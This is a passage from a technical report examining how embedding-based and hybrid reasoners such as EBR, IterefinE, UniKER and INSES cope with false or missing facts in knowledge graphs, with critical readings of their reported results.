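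Removing any one of the four axioms resolves the contradiction, which leaves four possible sets of three. The cautious method accepts a statement only if it follows from all four sets, and none of the original axioms does. The number of sets also grows quickly. An ontology with ten separate contradictions like this one would have 4¹⁰, or about a million.

Wang and colleagues use embeddings to choose among the consistent sets. They turn each axiom into a sentence or a triple and compute a vector for it. An axiom counts as more reliable if it appears in many of the sets and is similar in meaning to other axioms. An ordinary reasoner then uses the highest-scoring set. They report better results than earlier methods based on consistent subsets. But similarity is a weak guide to truth. The first axiom above has a similarity of 0.62 to the third and 0.41 to the second, probably because the first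 and third share a class name. A false axiom that used familiar names would also get a higher similarity score.

### How EBR answers a question

EBR avoids the problem of contradictions by not checking for them. It first turns the ontology into a knowledge graph. Class memberships become triples such as (t, type, Disease), relations between individuals stay as they are, and the class hierarchy becomes triples such as (Physicist, subclass of, Scientist). Other axioms, such as the one stating that nothing is both a disease and a drug, have no triple of their own.

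EBR then trains ComplEx on this graph. A triple counts as true if its score, after the sigmoid function, is at least a threshold γ, whether or not the graph contains it. Ordinary set operations do the rest:

- A class is the set of entities whose membership triples count as true.
- "And", "or" and "not" are intersection, union and complement.
- "Interacts with some protein" is the set of entities that have an interacts triple with at least one member of the protein set.
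- "Interacts with at least three proteins" works the same way, but counts the proteins.

With these operations, EBR can handle any class description in SHOIQ, a description logic slightly less expressive than the one behind the current version of OWL.

For the drug question, EBR collects the proteins with a sufficiently high assoc score for t, then the drugs with a sufficiently high interacts score for one of those proteins. With the link predictor's scores from the running example, the threshold determines the answer:

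| Threshold γ | Proteins of t | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | p1, p2 | d1, d2, d3 | admits the false answer |
| 0.5 | p1, p2 | d1, d2 | correct |
| 0.75 | p1 | d1 | misses d2 |

At a threshold of 0.75, interacts(p2, d2) still counts as true because it scores 0.8, but EBR never reaches p2 because assoc(t, p2) scores only 0.7. Any threshold above 0.4 and up to 0.7 gives the correct answer. EBR can reject d3 because it scores stored facts like any other triple, whereas QTO and FIT give them a score of 1.

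Applying the threshold to each link discards the uncertainty after every step. With γ = 0.5, a chain of three links that score 0.6 each yields an answer as certain as a chain of three links at 0.99, although the product of the scores is only 0.22 in the first case. Negation also has a different meaning in EBR. If an entity scores 0.45 as a drug, EBR treats it as a non-drug, whereas an OWL reasoner does so only if it can prove that the entity is not a drug.

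Kamdem Teyou and colleagues call EBR a neural reasoner. This report classes it as hybrid, because every intermediate result is a set of named entities, and as pre-trained, because the set operations never change the embeddings. It is also "pre" in the sense of Zhang and colleagues' survey, because it can determine which triples count as true before any logical step begins.

### EBR on damaged ontologies

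The tests used six datasets, ranging from Father, with 6 individuals, to Vicodi, a historical ontology with 33,238. Kamdem Teyou and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to compare the entities that EBR returned with those that symbolic reasoners return on the undamaged data.

On undamaged data, EBR matched the symbolic reasoners almost perfectly when its ComplEx vectors had 128 dimensions. With 32 dimensions, most of its scores on Carcinogenesis, a dataset about chemicals that cause cancer, were 0. TransE never scored above 0.2 on any dataset. The choice of threshold hardly affected the results, which suggests that most triples score close to 0 or 1.

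This accuracy may be a disadvantage when facts are false. Carcinogenesis has 22,372 individuals and about 74,000 assertions, so 128 numbers per individual is roughly 39 numbers per assertion. A model with that much capacity can memorize false facts along with true ones. If interacts(p1, d3) scored 0.98 instead of the 0.4 in the example, no useful threshold would remove d3.

To test EBR on false facts, Kamdem Teyou and colleagues injected random false axioms, at noise levels of 1% and 2% on the three largest datasets (Carcinogenesis, Mutagenesis and Vicodi) and 10% to 80% on the smaller ones. They report that the 1% and 2% levels corrupted 1,000 or more axioms per dataset, although 1% of the 47,804 axioms in Mutagenesis would be about 480.

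Four established reasoners, including Pellet and HermiT, failed on most of the noisy datasets because the false axioms caused contradictions. Two simpler symbolic programs kept working. The Fast Instance Checker (FIC) finds the individuals that fit a description without requiring the whole ontology to be consistent, and Structural is a lightweight variant of it. EBR scored higher than both on most datasets, but slightly lower than FIC on one, Semantic Bible.

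High scores at such low noise levels prove little by themselves. If a class has 100 true members and noise adds one false member, a program that accepts every stored fact still has a Jaccard similarity of 100/101, or 0.99. The comparisons with other reasoners are more informative. On Mutagenesis and Family, the false axioms caused no contradictions, like interacts(p1, d3), and EBR still had the best scores, so it must have rejected at least some of the false facts or made up for them with better answers elsewhere.

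Another experiment concerned concept learning, in which a program searches for a description that fits a set of positive examples and excludes the negative ones. A description might be "drugs that interact with a protein of t". The program needs a reasoner to check which individuals fit each candidate description. The table gives F1 scores for four such programs on datasets with 10% inconsistency:

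| Learning program | Carcinogenesis, EBR | Carcinogenesis, FIC | Vicodi, EBR | Vicodi, FIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCEL | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| CELOE | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| EvoLearner | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| CLIP | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Pellet returned nothing on either dataset. EBR beat FIC with every learner on Carcinogenesis, but on Vicodi it did better with two learners, worse with two, and slightly worse on average (0.455 against 0.49). Kamdem Teyou and colleagues conclude that EBR significantly outperforms traditional symbolic reasoners, which they say cannot work with inconsistencies. This holds for Pellet and HermiT, but FIC is also symbolic, and EBR's results against it are mixed. FIC was also at least as fast as EBR on every dataset. On Vicodi, FIC took 50.5 seconds and EBR took 78.1, not counting embedding training time.

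The evidence on missing facts is weaker. The researchers removed random axioms, and EBR matched or beat the other reasoners in most cases. But they did not track which facts they had removed, so many of the test questions may not have depended on any of them. Some scores rose as more axioms were removed. EBR's scores generally fell, as did the other reasoners', which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that EBR can still recover the full set of individuals.

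The reference answers also limit what the tests can measure. They come from running a symbolic reasoner on the original data, so EBR scores best when it matches that reasoner's output. If EBR predicts a true fact that the original data lacks, the prediction counts as an error.

### Link predictors under noise

EBR depends entirely on ComplEx, and earlier work had given reasons to doubt that link predictors tolerate errors. *Sparsity and Noise* (Pujara, Augustine and Getoor, 2017) pointed out that most embedding models had been tested on dense, human-curated graphs with few errors. It tested TransE and three related models on facts from NELL, a program that extracts them from web pages. Estimates of NELL's precision ranged from 75–85% for its confident extractions to 35–45% for a broader set.

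The four embedding models had to separate true from false among about 4,500 hand-labelled facts, and their areas under the precision–recall curve were between 0.70 and 0.78. NELL's own confidence scores gave 0.87, and PSL-KGI, a symbolic program that combines those scores with an ontology and weighted rules, reached 0.89. The embedding models all had the same F1 score, 0.783. Accepting every candidate would produce this score if about 64% of the labelled facts were true, so the models' best cut-offs may have rejected almost nothing.

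NELL's graph is both sparse and unreliable, so Pujara and colleagues used FB15K to test the two problems separately. For every model, corrupting facts did more harm than removing the same number of them. They then removed 300,000 facts and gradually added new ones, some of them corrupted. TransE improved steadily when few of the new facts were false, but the improvement levelled off or shrank when many were. Even when 90% of the additions were false, TransE ended up slightly better than with no additions.

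These models are old, but the problem persists. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) attributes it to training that assumes every stored triple is correct, so the vectors fit the errors too. It proposes giving each triple a confidence score so that doubtful triples have less influence on training. If interacts(p1, d3) had a low confidence score, the predictor would be less likely to score it highly. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) also describes embedding models as vulnerable to noisy triples, but its experiments add random noise to the entity vectors, which is a different problem from training on false facts.

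### Using logic to find the errors

*IterefinE* (Arora, Bedathur and colleagues, 2020) combines PSL-KGI with an embedding model because the two have different strengths. PSL-KGI first uses the ontology to infer each entity's type. A ComplEx or ConvE model (ConvE is another link predictor) then trains with these types as additional input, and its most and least plausible triples go back to PSL-KGI as evidence for the next round. The system is hybrid and jointly trained, much like pLogicNet, but unlike pLogicNet it can reject stored facts.

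To test it, Arora and colleagues corrupted 25% of the facts in three graphs by changing the subject, relation or object at random. They made sure that half of the corrupted facts still had entities of the right type, since a simple type check would catch the others. On the fourth graph, NELL, they used the errors of the extraction program itself. The table gives F1 scores for identifying the false facts:

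| Graph | Source of errors | ComplEx | PSL-KGI | IterefinE with ComplEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 | injected | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| YAGO3-10 | injected | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| WN18RR | injected | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| NELL | extraction program | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The combination doubles the score on FB15K-237 but is worse than PSL-KGI on WN18RR. Arora and colleagues trace this to the ontology. WN18RR's has 13 subclass statements and none about mutually exclusive classes, while FB15K-237's has 44,000 and 147,000 respectively. With so few statements, PSL-KGI infers types poorly, the embeddings learn from those types, and their poor predictions go back into PSL-KGI. Accuracy on WN18RR fell rapidly after the first round.

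On NELL, the one graph with real errors, IterefinE identified false facts no better than PSL-KGI alone. This is a single graph, and PSL-KGI can use its rich ontology, but IterefinE's large gains all came on graphs with artificial errors.

Two examples from YAGO3-10 show which errors IterefinE can find. One false fact gave the Irish rugby team Leinster the gender "Republic of Ireland", which is a type error. Another listed Richard Appleby as a player for Sporting Kansas City. A footballer can play for an American team, so the types are valid, but other facts linked Appleby to teams in the UK, and IterefinE rejected the claim. It could reject interacts(p1, d3) in the same way if the graph held enough other facts about d3.

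UniKER, which alternates strict rules with embeddings, deletes the lowest-scoring θ percent of triples in each round. Cheng and colleagues tested this on the Family graph after adding false triples equal to 40% of the original training data. They made each false triple by replacing the head or tail of a true one with a random entity. TransE alone had an MRR of 0.319 on the noisy graph. UniKER with TransE reached 0.466 at θ = 10, peaked at 0.523 at θ = 40, and fell to 0.486 at θ = 50.

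The improvement from θ = 10 to θ = 40 suggests that deleting triples helps. How much it helps is unclear, because Cheng and colleagues did not report a run without deletion, and the rules alone could account for much of the gain over TransE. On the clean graph, UniKER raised TransE's MRR from 0.453 to 0.916. The errors therefore lowered UniKER's score by more than 40%, even with the best setting. That setting is also hard to choose in practice. The best results came from deleting 40% per round, while false triples made up about 29% of the enlarged graph, and a user of a real graph wouldn't know what share of its triples is false.

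### Graphs that language models extract

Language models build many new knowledge graphs by extracting triples from text. *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras, 2026) measures how much the errors in such a graph matter, using CLUTRR's questions about invented families. A graph neural network trained on chains of two to four relations answered questions with chains of up to ten. It was right 60.69% of the time when given the true facts of each story, but only 24.88% when given facts extracted by Gemma 3 4B, a small language model.

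On average, the extracted graphs contained about 71% of the true facts. If facts were missing at random, a chain of two facts would be complete half the time, a chain of four 25% of the time, and a chain of ten 3% of the time. Missing facts could therefore explain much of the drop. Kelesis and colleagues don't report how many of the extracted facts were false, so their results can't separate the effect of false facts from that of missing ones.

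False or garbled facts seem to have done harm of their own. When Gemma 3 4B answered the questions itself, it got 13.45% right from the story alone and 1.64% when the prompt also included the facts it had extracted. With the story and the graph network's answer as a hint, it reached 19.75%, and adding the extracted facts lowered this to 14.98%. Llama 3.2 3B, another small model, did about equally well with and without the extracted facts. These models are weak reasoners, and Gemma 3 4B got only 59.16% right even when the prompt included the story and the correct answer. The results are weak evidence about graphs that a much larger model extracts.

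INSES, a system from Gao and Metaxas (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Edges*, tries to compensate for poor extraction while it answers a question. One common fault is that the same thing, or nearly the same thing, appears under several names. From an article about butterflies, one extraction method produced separate entities for "butterfly", "butterflies", "adult butterflies" and "female butterflies", and a search along stored links can't always get from one to another. INSES works in rounds:

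1. A language model picks out the entities in the question, and INSES finds the graph entities with the most similar vectors.
2. The language model looks at the triples around these entities, keeps the useful ones and discards the rest.
3. INSES adds entities whose vectors are very similar to the current ones, as if a link connected them. For example, it can jump from "Springfield" to "Springfield Illinois".
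4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to six times by default, until the language model judges that it has enough evidence.

The links INSES adds last for only one question. A permanent link between "butterflies" and "female butterflies" could lead a system to conclude that all butterflies lay eggs. Neural theorem provers can make the same mistake when they match symbols by similarity, but INSES has a language model that can drop a misleading match. INSES is pre-trained because its vectors come from a ready-made text model and don't change, and it is hybrid because it moves between named entities.

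Gao and Metaxas tested the parts of INSES on three sets of questions that each require several facts. On the hardest, MuSiQue, the share of exactly correct answers was 32% with the language model's selection alone and 44% with the similarity links added. The links added 5 and 6 points on the other two sets. Sending easy questions to ordinary text search added another 2 to 10 points. They did not test the links without the selection step, so the value of pruning bad links is unknown.

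On graphs that three extraction methods had built from the same 100 articles, INSES was also more accurate than each method's own search program, by 4.7% for KGGen, 9.1% for GraphRAG and 27.5% for OpenIE. The OpenIE graphs were by far the largest and most cluttered, averaging 265 links per article compared with 13 for GraphRAG. That fits the idea that selection helps with clutter, although the OpenIE search program may have been the weakest of the three.

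INSES mainly treats a triple as bad when it is irrelevant to the question. On the drug question, the language model would probably keep linked(t, p2) as evidence, and so find d2. It would have just as much reason to keep interacts(p1, d3), because that triple also looks like the evidence needed to answer the question. It could reject interacts(p1, d3) only if it had learned elsewhere that p1 and d3 don't interact.

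### Random and systematic errors

Most of the experiments in this section inject errors at random, and random errors are the easiest kind for embeddings to ignore. Suppose a graph holds 50 false interacts facts, each pairing a drug with a protein picked at random from 1,000. Hardly any two will have anything in common, so a model with limited capacity does better by fitting the regularities among the true facts. TransE may have gained slightly from additions that were 90% false because the few true ones reinforced existing patterns, while the false ones pushed the embeddings in inconsistent directions.

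Errors from an extraction program often have a common cause. Suppose a company makes 60 drugs and prints the same warning about p1 on all its leaflets. A program reads the leaflets and wrongly records that 50 of the drugs interact with p1. The number of errors is the same as before, but now a rule that the company's drugs interact with p1 has a confidence of 50/60, or 83%. A rule miner would keep this rule, and a link predictor would learn much the same pattern. Both would predict that the other ten drugs interact with p1.

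Methods that remove implausible facts also miss such errors. If d3 were one of the 50 drugs, EBR's link predictor might give interacts(p1, d3) a score of 0.9, and the false answer would pass any reasonable threshold. UniKER deletes the lowest-scoring triples, which would more likely be true but unusual facts. An ontology wouldn't help either, because every false fact has entities of the right types.

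NELL contains real extraction errors, and the evidence from it is mixed. The link predictors that Pujara and colleagues and Arora and colleagues tested on NELL were worse than PSL-KGI at separating true from false facts, and adding embeddings to PSL-KGI didn't improve its F1 score for false facts. But ComplEx alone had a higher F1 score for false facts on NELL than on any of the graphs with injected errors. These results don't isolate the effect of patterned errors, because NELL also differs from those graphs in its sparsity, ontology and share of false facts. A clean test would inject the same number of errors into the same graph, once scattered and once in patterns.

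*Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) tests systems that search graphs for several connected facts, and its injected errors are closer to real ones. One type replaces a specific relation with a vague one such as "associated with" or "linked with", much as the drug graph records linked(t, p2) where it should have assoc(t, p2). Another swaps in a wrong entity of the same type, as in interacts(p1, d3). A third replaces a relation with its opposite or with one that doesn't fit, for example parent with child or winner with loser. Each error looks more realistic, but the wrong entities are still chosen at random, so the errors need not form a pattern like that of the 50 drugs.

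Finding a completely consistent error takes evidence from outside the graph, such as the source text, a sample of facts that people have checked, or a second source. For example, if a program reversed parent and child in every fact it extracted, the graph would be as regular as a correct one, and a link predictor would fit it equally well.
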